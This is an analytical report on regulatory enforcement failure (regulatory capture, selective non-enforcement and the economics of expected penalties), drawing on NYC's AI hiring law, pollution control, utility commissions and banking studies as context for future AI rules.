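# How regulated industries defeat or erode enforcement, and what this means for AI rules

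## How a rule is enforced and where enforcement can fail

Enforcement is the series of steps a public authority takes to apply a rule to a firm, from monitoring the firm to collecting a fine. A rule can stay in law and change little if those steps do not happen. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from screening candidates with automated hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked the software for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents, according to the law firm summary *Critical audit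 of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026).

Economists, lawyers and sociologists have studied failures of this kind for more than half a century, and much of their evidence comes from pollution control. The same questions now arise for frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that develop them.

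### From monitoring to collection

Enforcement starts with monitoring, and the legislature determines how much an agency can monitor by setting its budget and powers. *Null Compliance* points out that Local Law 144 gives the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) no proactive powers of investigation, so the department depends on complaints. Firms can also obstruct monitoring. In *Making Things Stick*, a survey of environmental enforcement, Heyes (1998) gives the example of American factories, where the constitutional protection against searches obliges inspectors to begin with remote sensors outside the fence. A firm can make the readings less accurate by buying more land around its plant. In digital markets, the obstacle is more often access to data. Ido Sivan-Sevilla, in The Regulatory Review's *Why Is Tech Regulation so Hard?* (2026), notes that Facebook shut the accounts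 of New York University researchers who wanted to see how it delivers advertisements.

An inspector must also be able to recognise a violation. Under Local Law 144, each employer judges for itself whether its software weighs heavily enough in hiring to fall under the law. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell a violation from a lawful exemption, and the student investigators' counts do not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Complaints can also fail to reach the enforcer. When state auditors placed test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached DCWP. Official compliance figures are unreliable for the same reasons. A firm usually counts as compliant until somebody establishes otherwise, so fewer inspections can raise the published rate. Heyes cites a 1979 study by US federal auditors, which found that only 3% of the sources the Environmental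 Protection Agency (EPA) had listed as meeting air emission standards actually met them.

Once officials know of a violation, they or their superiors can still decline to open a case, often as a matter of routine. *A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle, 2004) describes how the Norwegian Pollution Control Authority normally begins with a warning letter and takes no further action if the firm documents by a deadline that it now complies. Sivan-Sevilla describes a more troubling case, in which Britain's data protection authority inspected the digital advertising industry, detected violations and then hesitated to stop them.

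A sanction may require action by several bodies. In Norway the pollution authority can itself levy a coercive fine or withdraw a permit, but a prison sentence requires a police investigation, a prosecutor and a conviction in court, and a case can end at any of these stages. Legislators also set the maximum penalty. Local Law 144 allows penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but does not specify whether a violation means one software system, one applicant or one job posting.

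A firm that loses can usually appeal, and a court may annul the penalty, reduce it or send the matter back. Even an unsuccessful appeal can delay payment and occupy the agency's lawyers. If a penalty remains, the firm can still obstruct collection by hiding assets or going bankrupt. Collection is expensive even when it succeeds. Under Superfund, the American programme that makes polluters pay for cleaning up land, the think tank Resources for the Future conjectured that enforcement and transaction costs could reach 50 cents for every dollar that polluters paid towards clean-up. Most of that went on finding those responsible and getting them to pay.

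### The expected penalty

The standard way of working out what these gaps are worth to a firm comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. Becker treats offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits like anyone else. Let *p* be the probability that an offence ends in conviction, *f* the punishment in money terms, *Y* the income from the offence and *U* the value that the offender places on income. The expected utility of offending is then

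EU = *p* · U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · U(*Y*)

and a person offends if this exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a firm that neither seeks nor avoids risk, the decision reduces to a simpler comparison, which Heyes sets out: the firm complies only if the cost of complying is no greater than *p* × *f*, the expected penalty.

In an invented example, a firm saves $50 million by ignoring a rule and faces a 20% chance of a $10 million fine. Its expected penalty is 0.20 × $10 million, or $2 million, so it gains $48 million on average by breaking the rule. More inspectors alone would not deter it, because even if the fine were certain, it would still gain $40 million. If the chance stayed at 20%, the fine would have to exceed $250 million before complying cost less than breaking the rule.

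Industry pressure can lower either the probability of a penalty or its size. Budget cuts, withheld data and officials who prefer not to open cases all lower the probability. So does litigation, because penalties can be overturned on appeal. Statutory caps, generous settlements, and discounts for firms that report themselves or set up compliance programmes reduce the size of the penalty. Regulators offer these discounts to encourage good conduct, but *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that they can increase social harm by making misconduct more profitable where deterrence is already weak. Postponing a rule reduces the probability to zero until the new date, and repealing it removes the penalty for future conduct. A concession can lower the probability by suspending the rule, or the size of the penalty by softening the sanction. An amendment that narrows a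 firm's duties also cuts the cost of complying, so recorded compliance may rise while the public gets less protection.

In the invented example, halving either the probability of punishment or the fine lowers the expected penalty to $1 million. Real offenders may respond differently to the two changes. Becker noted a widespread view among people with judicial experience that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and showed that, on his theory, this holds only if offenders like risk. Offenders who dislike risk would be deterred more by a larger fine than by a proportionate increase in the probability of punishment. The formula also suggests that regulators could save money by catching very few offenders and fining them enormously. Heyes gives a reason why legislators and courts resist this policy, which is that monitoring errors would force some innocent firms to pay the enormous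 fine.

### Harrington's puzzle

By this reasoning, violations should be common wherever inspections are rare and fines are small. In 1988 Winston Harrington drew attention to a large apparent exception. Regulators in the United States inspected most sources of pollution infrequently and seldom fined the violators they found, yet observers thought the sources complied much of the time.

Harrington's own explanation was a model in which the regulator sorts firms by their record. The regulator rarely inspects firms with clean records, and moves firms that have recently violated the rule to a group with stricter monitoring and sanctions. A violation therefore exposes a firm to this stricter treatment as well as the immediate fine. The model works in theory, but Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that the result does not necessarily hold when firms'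 compliance costs differ and the regulator does not know them. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the idea in a laboratory, where participants moved between two groups with different chances of inspection and different fines. Participants' behaviour changed less sharply than the model predicts.

Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, proposed that agencies bargain, tolerating violations in some contexts to obtain more compliance in others. If they are right, an agency that leaves many violations unpunished could be making the best of a difficult position. Managers may also comply simply because they want to obey the law. *Certainty of Punishment*, a paper on environmental enforcement, draws on research in which small monetary incentives crowded out such motives and on studies that associate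 explicit threats and coercive enforcement styles with lower compliance.

Nyborg and Telle doubt that there is much of a puzzle to explain. In their Norwegian data, which cover 1992 to 2000, the authority inspected firms that had to file annual environmental reports about once every 27 months, ranging from 15 months for the most hazardous class to 70 for the least, and it seldom fined the violators it detected. But the violations it treated leniently were minor and common. Serious violations carried a credible threat of harsh punishment and were rare, much as Becker's theory predicts. Infrequent inspections can also detect lasting violations, such as missing equipment or a neglected internal audit system, though a visit every other year will not catch somebody who pours hazardous liquid into a river for five minutes a month.

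The American evidence for high compliance also looks weak. Some of the studies that Nyborg and Telle reviewed reported violation rates far above 50%, and several later papers based the claim of high compliance on Harrington's article or its sources. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (2006), the published version of Nyborg and Telle's paper, calls the claim a hypothesis rather than an established fact, which seems the safer reading. It means that counts of inspections and fines are a poor measure of a regulator unless one knows what happens to a firm that keeps violating.

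### The enforcement pyramid and the need for discretion

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the enforcement pyramid in 1992 to address the problem of firms that keep violating rules. At the base, the regulator persuades. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then seeks criminal prosecution, and at the top it suspends or revokes the firm's licence. The regulator escalates only as far as the firm's resistance requires and moves back down when the firm reforms. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite describes this as signalling, in which a visible capacity to escalate gives firms a reason to cooperate at the base. Chester Bowles, drawing on experience at the American price control office during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The remaining 75% would probably obey too, but only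 if the threat to the evaders was credible.

The middle steps of the enforcement pyramid matter as much as the top. An agency whose only penalty is to close a plant or take a television station off the air can rarely use it, and firms know this. Norway's authority had more options, from warning letters to coercive fines to a formal accusation that could lead to prosecution.

In New York, DCWP made little use of measures stronger than education. It told the city council that it took an "education-first approach" and had not received a significant number of complaints. The law provided for daily fines, but employers had little reason to expect one because complaints went astray and reviewers overlooked problems. After the state audit, DCWP accepted most of its recommendations, including better handling of complaints, and DLA Piper advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement.

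Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that one reason for the pyramid's popularity is that it gives regulators a theoretical endorsement of the professional autonomy they already want. That autonomy rests on enforcement discretion, an official's lawful freedom to choose which violations to pursue, within limits set by statutes and courts. Some discretion is unavoidable. Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, because catching and punishing offenders uses resources that may be worth more than the harm they prevent. In a study of oil spills in American waters that Heyes summarises, preventing the release of one more gallon cost $5.50 in 1986 dollars, including $1.52 for additional Coast Guard patrols. A law that requires inspectors to visit every establishment on a fixed schedule takes them away from dangerous plants to inspect harmless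 ones.

A sensible decision not to enforce a rule can look the same from outside as giving in to the industry. An official may leave a case unopened because there is a worse offender to pursue, because the agency has struck a bargain, or because the industry has won the official over. Telling these reasons apart requires evidence about causes as well as outcomes, and several may apply in a single case. Capture explains why a regulator goes easy on an industry. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) recounts George Stigler's 1971 argument that capture is a predictable result of firms having concentrated stakes while consumers' interests are scattered. A captured regulator may well practise selective non-enforcement, but that term describes what officials do, whatever their reasons.

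| Way of failing | What happens | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | The regulator steadily favours the industry over the public interest | The industry's own influence is the cause |
| Selective non-enforcement | Officials leave the rule in law but do not apply it to certain firms, sectors or violations | Officials could act and choose not to |
| Weakened enforcer | The regulator lacks the staff, money, information or powers to do its work | Officials may want to act and cannot |
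| Concession | A government suspends or softens the rule | Disruption, threats or public anger prompt the retreat |
| Postponement, dilution or repeal | Lawmakers delay the rule, narrow it or remove it | The law itself changes, through a formal decision |

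## Regulatory capture: what it means and how it is measured

A lenient regulator is captured only if the industry's own influence caused the leniency, so a researcher has to show that cause before calling an agency captured. For several decades, few tried very hard to do this. Researchers worked from a theory that predicted capture almost everywhere, and they often took decisions that favoured an industry as confirmation.

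### Stigler's theory

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler asked, in *The theory of economic regulation*, how an industry can win favours from a government that needs the votes of the people who pay for them. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now identify the article with that idea.

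1. Governments can coerce, and an industry can use that power to raise its profits through subsidies, barriers to new firms, restraints on substitute products or price-fixing.
2. A policy that enriches one industry usually costs each voter little, so few voters find it worthwhile to learn about the policy or fight it.
3. Each firm in the industry has a great deal at stake, and the firms are often few enough to organise.
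4. Political parties need votes and resources, and an organised industry can supply both.
5. Parties will therefore, as a rule, give industries regulation that benefits them.

Stigler illustrated the second premise with the American quota on imported oil, which he thought cost the country $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. That was about $25 per American at the time, too little to make most people study energy policy. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the refiners, but he argued that they didn't request one because they would have had to share it with every new firm that entered the business. From this he hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

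The third premise draws on Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Members of a group benefit from a successful lobbying campaign whether or not they helped to pay for it, so each is tempted to leave the expense to others. Suppose a campaign costs $10 million and would bring an industry $500 million. A firm with a tenth of the market would gain $50 million and could sensibly pay for the whole campaign. A consumer who stands to lose $25 would not pay for even a small part of the opposing campaign, and could not expect a contribution to change the outcome. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler concluded from Olson's work that producers, as the more compact group, will organise more successfully. Stigler was more cautious about this step than many of his followers. He wrote that economists lacked a satisfactory theory of group behaviour and offered the advantage of concentrated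 industries as a plausible conjecture.

He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to them. He expected looser limits where many farmers owned trucks, where railroads mostly ran long hauls and so had less to fear, and where the roads were good. The estimated effects were in the expected direction, and together these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railroads' involvement was plain in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

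Stigler's results for occupational licensing were weaker. He examined when states began to license eleven occupations, from barbers to veterinarians, and expected large and urban occupations to win licensing earlier. More than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and he acknowledged that the results were not robust. The trucking results also fit a less sweeping theory than his own, because farmers influenced the rules as well as railroads, and so, by his account, did a public worried about road damage.

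### When politicians side with voters

Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he did not say how much an industry should expect to win. His colleague Sam Peltzman supplied an answer in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In Peltzman's model, a politician sets the price *P* that an industry may charge and wants as much political support, *M*, as possible. Support falls as the price rises, because voters dislike high prices, and rises with the industry's profit, π, because the industry rewards its friends. The politician raises the price until the support lost among voters equals the support gained from the industry:

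−∂*M*/∂*P* = (∂*M*/∂π) × (dπ/d*P*)

Profit peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, so dπ/d*P* is zero there. A slightly lower price would barely reduce the industry's profit and would still please voters, so the politician stops short of the monopoly price. The price will usually still settle above the competitive level, because a small rise benefits the firms enough to outweigh the votes it loses. In Peltzman's model, the industry therefore gets part of what it wants, and its share shrinks when voters start to notice.

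In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson instead sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs each fall on a small group or are widely spread, which gives four kinds of politics.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs are widely spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: organised groups fight each other, as truckers and railroads did | Client politics: the beneficiaries face little opposition, as with limits on new airlines |
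| **Benefits are widely spread** | Entrepreneurial politics: somebody has to rouse the public against an organised industry, as with pollution and car safety laws | Majoritarian politics: no small group has a special stake, as with general pensions |

Capture is most likely under client politics. Pollution and safety laws fall under entrepreneurial politics, and Stigler's theory has trouble explaining why legislatures pass them. A campaigner or a scandal can overcome the industry's advantage long enough to pass a law. But applying the law takes years, and the industry still bears the cost after the public has moved on. Years after an agency is created under entrepreneurial politics, the firms it regulates may therefore be the only ones still following its work.

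Peltzman later softened Stigler's claim. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that some health and safety rules do more good than harm but also protect large firms from competition. Many small innovators cannot easily afford the testing required for new drugs, and the compliance costs of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. These effects do not show whether large firms arranged them.

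### What counts as proof

In a 1975 note, Stigler wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, blame this principle for a generation of careless diagnoses of capture. They quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners and organisations that represent them is almost certain to find some.

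Historians, too, have sometimes relied on weak evidence of capture. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission could be useful to the railroads because it satisfied the popular demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would favor them more as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted.

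One proposed test for capture has three parts. Anyone alleging capture should define the public interest specifically enough for others to show the definition wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited from the shift is not enough. One workable standard for the public interest is what the legislature meant the law to do, which courts already assess. However, ProMarket points out that there is no agreement on the measurements and warning signs that would identify capture more generally.

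A recent case from Ohio meets the test for regulatory capture. *Power Play* (2023), a study of campaign contributions by electric utilities, recounts how prosecutors charged the utility FirstEnergy with bribing state politicians to install a friendly lobbyist as head of the commission that set its rates. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted paying $4.3 million to the incoming chairman in return for help with its legislative and regulatory aims, and accepted a $230 million penalty. The chairman denied the charges later brought against him and died before trial. The public interest was for customers to pay for the cost of their electricity, under rates that an honest commission had reviewed. Policy moved away from that interest when the legislature made customers subsidise two nuclear plants and the commission excused the company's utilities from a rate review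 due in 2024. The company's admissions establish that it intended to influence policy in its favour and acted to do so.

The Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting fails the test. Later writers attributed the decision to existing stations that wanted to keep competitors out. Moss and Carpenter report in the volume's *Conclusion* that David Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the record and found no sign that the broadcasters had tried to exert improper influence. The broadcasters would hardly have needed to, because listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision, which kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

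Most allegations fall between these two. The Civil Aeronautics Board admitted no new trunk airlines between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article in 1971, and a Justice Department official told the Senate in 1975 that regulatory agencies generally used their discretion in favour of the firms they regulated. Carpenter and Moss consider the board the American case closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find proof of industry intent and action elusive. Another common example is the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Christopher Carrigan found that the oil industry pressed the agency, but that voters and elected legislators also pushed it to favour the industry and gave it aims that were hard to reconcile.

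The Ohio case also shows how demanding the test is. The proof exists because the company committed a crime and then confessed to it. Firms that get similar results through legal donations and private meetings seldom leave such records, and Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real capture. They think it is currently more common to see capture where there is none. It seems sensible for outsiders to conclude that a regulator is captured only when the test is met, and to treat weaker evidence as a reason to investigate further.

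Showing that capture exists also does not show how much harm it does. In the simplest version of Carpenter and Moss's scheme, capture is weak if a regulation's benefits still exceed its ordinary costs plus the damage done by industry influence, and strong if they fall short. Suppose a rule brings benefits of $100 million at a cost of $40 million. If industry influence does $30 million of damage, the public is still $30 million better off with the rule than without it. If it does $70 million of damage, the public is $10 million worse off, and the legislature should replace or remove the rule. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare, so they object to writers who treat the existence of capture as enough to justify deregulation. That reasoning is still popular. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026), for example, cites the danger of capture by large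 technology companies among its reasons to avoid new laws written for particular technologies.

The airlines and truckers Stigler described wanted more regulation because it kept competitors out, but firms that face safety or environmental rules usually want less. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where firms get a regulation weakened in its wording, application or enforcement, and they believe this has become the more common form of capture. Weak application and enforcement matter most for this report, because an industry that gets them has no need to change the law.

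### Money, jobs, information and outlook

Firms can influence a regulator in several ways, some much easier to document than others. The most familiar is money. Bribes like FirstEnergy's are illegal and probably unusual in the United States, but contributions to the politicians who control an agency's budget and appointments are legal. Electric utilities gave $115 million to state candidates and parties in the 2018 election cycle, according to *Power Play*. Money can also buy the means to threaten an official, since a company with lawyers and political allies can make her life difficult without offering her anything.

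The prospect of a job in industry can affect how officials enforce the rules. An inspector or government lawyer who hopes to join the industry may avoid offending future employers, which is the usual worry about the "revolving door" between agencies and firms. But the prospect of a job can also encourage tougher enforcement, because a law firm that defends companies against the government may prefer to hire a government lawyer who has won cases against such companies. Determining which effect is larger requires data.

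Regulators can come to depend on industry for information without being personally rewarded for it. Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how firms can gain control over rulemaking by supplying huge amounts of technical material. American agencies must address the comments they receive or risk losing in court, while consumer and environmental groups cannot afford to keep up. An agency may also rely on firms simply because they know more. The political scientist Nolan McCarty uses a theoretical model to show that regulation of a complex activity can favour industry even when officials are pursuing the public interest, and that the result may still be better for the public than either a ban or no regulation. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, such reliance is capture only if the firms deliberately used it to move policy away from the public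 interest.

Shared outlook is the hardest to prove. James Kwak calls it cultural capture, in which officials come to see the world as the industry does and favour it while sincerely believing that they are serving the public. He attributes this to social ties, the industry's prestige and officials' tendency to identify with people like themselves. Officials influenced this way have nothing to hide and may not notice the influence. Pro-industry beliefs can also come from outside the industry, since the intellectual climate can change for many reasons. Carpenter and Moss would call the result capture only if firms had set out to shape officials' thinking and the public had suffered for it.

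### The regulator who fears complaints

The economist Clare Leaver argues in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009) that public-spirited officials may also go easy on firms that have neither bribed them nor won them over, because the officials want to keep their own mistakes out of the public eye. A firm knows a good deal about its own affairs, so it is well placed to expose a regulator who has treated it too harshly, but it has no reason to expose one who has been too lenient.

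In the model, a regulator must decide whether to be tough with an electric utility, for example by opening a review to cut its rates, or to be generous and leave the rates alone. She should be tough if the utility's costs are low and generous if they are high, but only the utility knows its costs. The regulator gets a signal about the costs, which is more reliable if she is more able. She wants to make the right decision, but she also cares what her peers and future employers think of her ability. The utility announces in advance that it will publicise any tough decision that turns out to be wrong, and otherwise keep quiet.

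Some invented numbers show how the threat works. Suppose half of regulators are able and read the utility's costs correctly 90% of the time, the rest do so 60% of the time, and everybody expects them to act on their readings. An observer who learns that a tough decision was mistaken will put the chance that the regulator is able at 20%. If she is tough and the utility stays silent, the estimate rises to 60%. If she is generous, the observer learns nothing and the estimate stays at 50%. A less able regulator whose reading favors a tough decision has a 60% chance of being right, so being tough gives her an average reputation of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%, or 44%, while being generous gives her 50%. An able regulator with the same reading can expect 56% from being tough, so she has no such reason to back down.

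Whether the less able regulator gives way depends on how much she cares about her reputation compared with doing the job well. If she always gave way, observers would treat toughness as a sign of ability, which would give her a reason to be tough. In Leaver's model, less able regulators therefore sometimes follow their signals and sometimes choose generosity regardless. As a result, firms get generous treatment too often, and the bias grows as reputation matters more.

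Leaver expects longer terms of office to help, because a commissioner with years left to serve has less reason to worry about her next job. Reformers who fear bribery tend to favour short terms and limits on later employment instead. Leaver tested her prediction on American state utility commissions and the private electric companies they regulate. If fear of complaint is the problem, longer terms should bring more rate reviews when a company's costs are falling and its customers are due a price cut. They should bring fewer if companies bribe commissioners and find it cheaper to do so when commissioners stay longer.

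The results favoured the fear-of-complaint explanation. In the 2007 working paper, Leaver estimated that moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the annual probability of a review by about 12 percentage points for companies with the lowest operating costs and had no effect for those with the highest. The average effect was about 6 points. An extra year was also associated with household electricity prices that were 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Leaver put the saving at around $20 per household a year, but that figure is based on annual use of about 30,800 kilowatt-hours. At 10,000 kilowatt-hours, which is closer to the American average, the saving would be about $7.

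Leaver allowed for unobserved differences between companies and for the possibility that states chose term lengths for reasons connected with electricity prices, which makes the study more persuasive than a simple comparison of states. It contradicts one version of capture, in which long terms make bribery cheaper. But Carpenter and Moss count threats of political or legal retaliation as a means of capture, so by their definition a utility that deliberately frightened a commission into leniency could have captured it. Whether or not this counts as capture, a ban on later industry jobs would do little to change the behavior of an official who mainly fears public criticism from a utility.

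### What the statistical studies found

Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, also treat leniency as a response to a possible fight. They argue that companies spend money on politics partly to show regulators that they are willing to contest decisions politically. Their model predicts that large donors will comply less than small ones, but that the regulator will still monitor them less. They found strong evidence for this in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear plants and the political spending of the plants' parent companies. The large donors' lower compliance makes it harder to argue that they were inspected less because they ran better plants. However, companies chose how much to spend, and the biggest spenders may have differed from the others in ways that also affected inspections.

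Corporate fraud gives a larger sample and a clearer measure of delay. *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (Yu and Yu, 2008) combined American companies' lobbying reports with a set of large frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004. Fraudulent companies that lobbied escaped detection for 117 days longer on average than those that did not, and regulators were 38% less likely to be the ones who caught them. The version published in 2011 gives the same figures. In Becker's terms, lobbying was associated with a lower chance of punishment at any given time. The paper estimates that a 90-day delay was worth $36.5 million to a typical lobbying company with a two-year fraud, which spent about $4 million on lobbying over those two years.

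The 38% should be read against a low baseline, because regulators missed the great majority of the frauds in the sample whether or not the company lobbied. They caught only 17% overall and 12% at companies that lobbied, according to Sunlight Foundation's *Do lobbying and campaign contributions help corporate fraudsters?* (2012). Analysts, employees and others exposed most of the rest.

It is harder to show that lobbying causes the delay in detection than to show that the delay exists. Companies raised their lobbying spending by 29% while a fraud was under way, which suggests that some were trying to protect themselves, but also that fraud may lead to lobbying as well as the reverse. Yu and Yu adjusted for company size, industry and several other factors, but could not adjust for everything that makes a company both good at concealing fraud and likely to lobby. Their sample also includes only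 detected frauds, so if lobbying helps some companies escape detection for good, the study understates the effect of lobbying.

Two further studies link companies' political connections to the consequences of misconduct. Fulmer and Knill, as summarised by the Sunlight Foundation, studied executives accused of financial fraud. Where the company's political action committee had contributed in the first year of the fraud, the accused spent 5.81 fewer years in prison and received bans from corporate office that were 2.90 years shorter. Prosecutors and judges helped to decide those sentences, so the difference does not reflect the regulator's conduct alone. McCarten, Diaz‐Rainey and colleagues (2022), in *Political connections, tacit power and corporate misconduct*, found that politically connected companies concealed misconduct for longer before shareholders sued, and then paid larger settlements.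 Private lawsuits can therefore take back some of what a company gains from a slow regulator, at least when someone discovers the misconduct.

The largest estimate comes from banking. In *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, Lambert (2019) used data on all commercial and savings banks in the United States and found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start an enforcement action against a bank that lobbied. The lobbying banks also took more risk and performed worse than their peers. This counts against the innocent explanation that sound banks might lobby to inform officials about their business, and that officials might then reasonably spend their time on other banks.

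Lambert also tried to account for the possibility that banks may start lobbying because they are in trouble. He used instrumental variables, a method that relies on an outside factor that affects enforcement only by changing how likely a bank is to lobby. The comparison then uses only differences in lobbying that the bank's own condition did not cause. This supports a causal reading better than the fraud and nuclear studies can, provided the outside factor has no other connection with enforcement. No statistical test can fully confirm that assumption. A research brief from the Cato Institute concludes that the evidence fits capture better than the alternatives but cannot rule out some role for information.

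*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) has the cleanest design, though it does not look at lobbying. It compares federal and state supervisors, who in many American states take turns examining the same state-chartered banks on a schedule fixed in advance. Since the bank is the same and cannot choose its examiner, differences between banks do not explain the results. Federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks with more lenient state supervisors also failed more often.

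That is strong evidence that the choice of supervisor changes how strictly the rules apply, but much weaker evidence of capture. Agarwal and colleagues linked the leniency to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to their smaller resources. They found no support for the idea that supervisors were seeking jobs in banking. Similarly, in workplace safety, Jung and Makowsky (2013), in *The Determinants of Federal and State Enforcement of Workplace Safety Regulations*, examined 1.6 million inspections from 1990 to 2010 and found that state inspectors recorded fewer violations, including serious ones, as unemployment rose. Inspectors may go easy on an employer because the area depends on it for jobs, even if it has never lobbied them. This is an effect of structural power, and researchers who measured only leniency could easily mistake it for capture.

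Research on regulators' later careers gives the least support to the common suspicion that they go easy on industry to win private jobs. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces American securities law, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Those who later left for private law firms were, if anything, more aggressive than their colleagues, judging by the damages they collected, whether they named the chief executive as a defendant and whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case. This fits the idea that government lawyers improve their prospects by showing that they can win. But the link may not be causal, because ambitious lawyers may both fight harder and leave sooner. The sample also contains only cases that the commission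 had decided to bring, so it would not capture lawyers' efforts to please future employers by arguing against opening a case.

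## Selective non-enforcement: rules that stay in law but are not applied

In selective non-enforcement, officials leave a rule in law but choose not to apply it to certain firms, sectors or violations. They may be repaying an industry, courting voters or sparing people from a law the officials consider foolish. Identifying it requires asking whether the agency could have enforced the rule, whether it chose not to, and who gained.

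An agency could have acted if it had the legal power, the staff and money, and enough evidence of a violation. If it lacked any of these, or if a backlog or slow procedure kept it from using its powers, it was weak rather than unwilling. Politicians can blur this difference because, as the political scientist Alisha Holland points out in *Voting for Forbearance* (2015), a government can withdraw an agency's resources as a way of not enforcing a law. It therefore matters who cut the budget and whether the agency still pursues similar violations by other firms.

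The best evidence that officials chose not to enforce a rule is a written instruction. Without one, a researcher has to find a pattern, such as inspectors closing cases in one industry that they would pursue in another. Who gained from the lack of enforcement is a clue to its cause, but not proof that officials chose it.

### Priorities, waivers and forbearance

Every agency sets priorities. In 2021 the US Department of Homeland Security told immigration officers to concentrate on suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and people who had recently entered the country unlawfully. Texas and Louisiana sued, arguing that two statutes required the department to arrest many others as well. But the department did not have the resources to arrest everyone those statutes covered, and no administration had since Congress put them in their current form in 1996.

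A violator low on an agency's list of priorities still runs some risk, because officers may finish the urgent cases. Selective non-enforcement removes most of that risk for a whole group, so the probability in Becker's formula falls close to zero for as long as the policy lasts. One test of the difference is whether the agency would pursue the neglected violations if its budget doubled. An agency that was only setting priorities would start to, while one practising selective non-enforcement would not.

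A formal waiver is permission not to comply with a rule. An official grants it under a power in the law, often with conditions. Unlike a firm with a valid waiver, a firm that relies on selective non-enforcement is still breaking the law, and a later government may penalise it.

Holland's term "forbearance" comes closer. She defines it as "intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law". She calls it weak enforcement when the state lacks the capacity to punish, and legalisation when the state gives up its right to punish, as in an amnesty. She studies Latin American politicians who let poor people squat on land or sell goods in the street. In a survey experiment in Bogotá, 60% of poor voters thought a candidate who promised not to enforce such laws served their interests, compared with 25% for a candidate who planned to enforce them.

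Much selective non-enforcement is also forbearance, but it also includes decisions by career officials that serve no political end. Holland's theory in *Forbearance* is about politicians, who withhold sanctions "to maximize votes as well as rents" (Holland 2016, abstract). She expects rich and poor voters alike to reject leniency that mainly benefits the wealthy. That would give politicians a reason to be lenient with companies quietly, unless a great many voters like the company's product.

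### Who can challenge a refusal to enforce

In the United States, very few people can challenge selective non-enforcement in court. The leading case began when prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for that purpose, and the agency refused. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals. The Court reasoned that an agency is better placed than a judge to decide whether it would win and whether its money would do more good elsewhere. It added that refusing to act does not use force against anyone's liberty or property and resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

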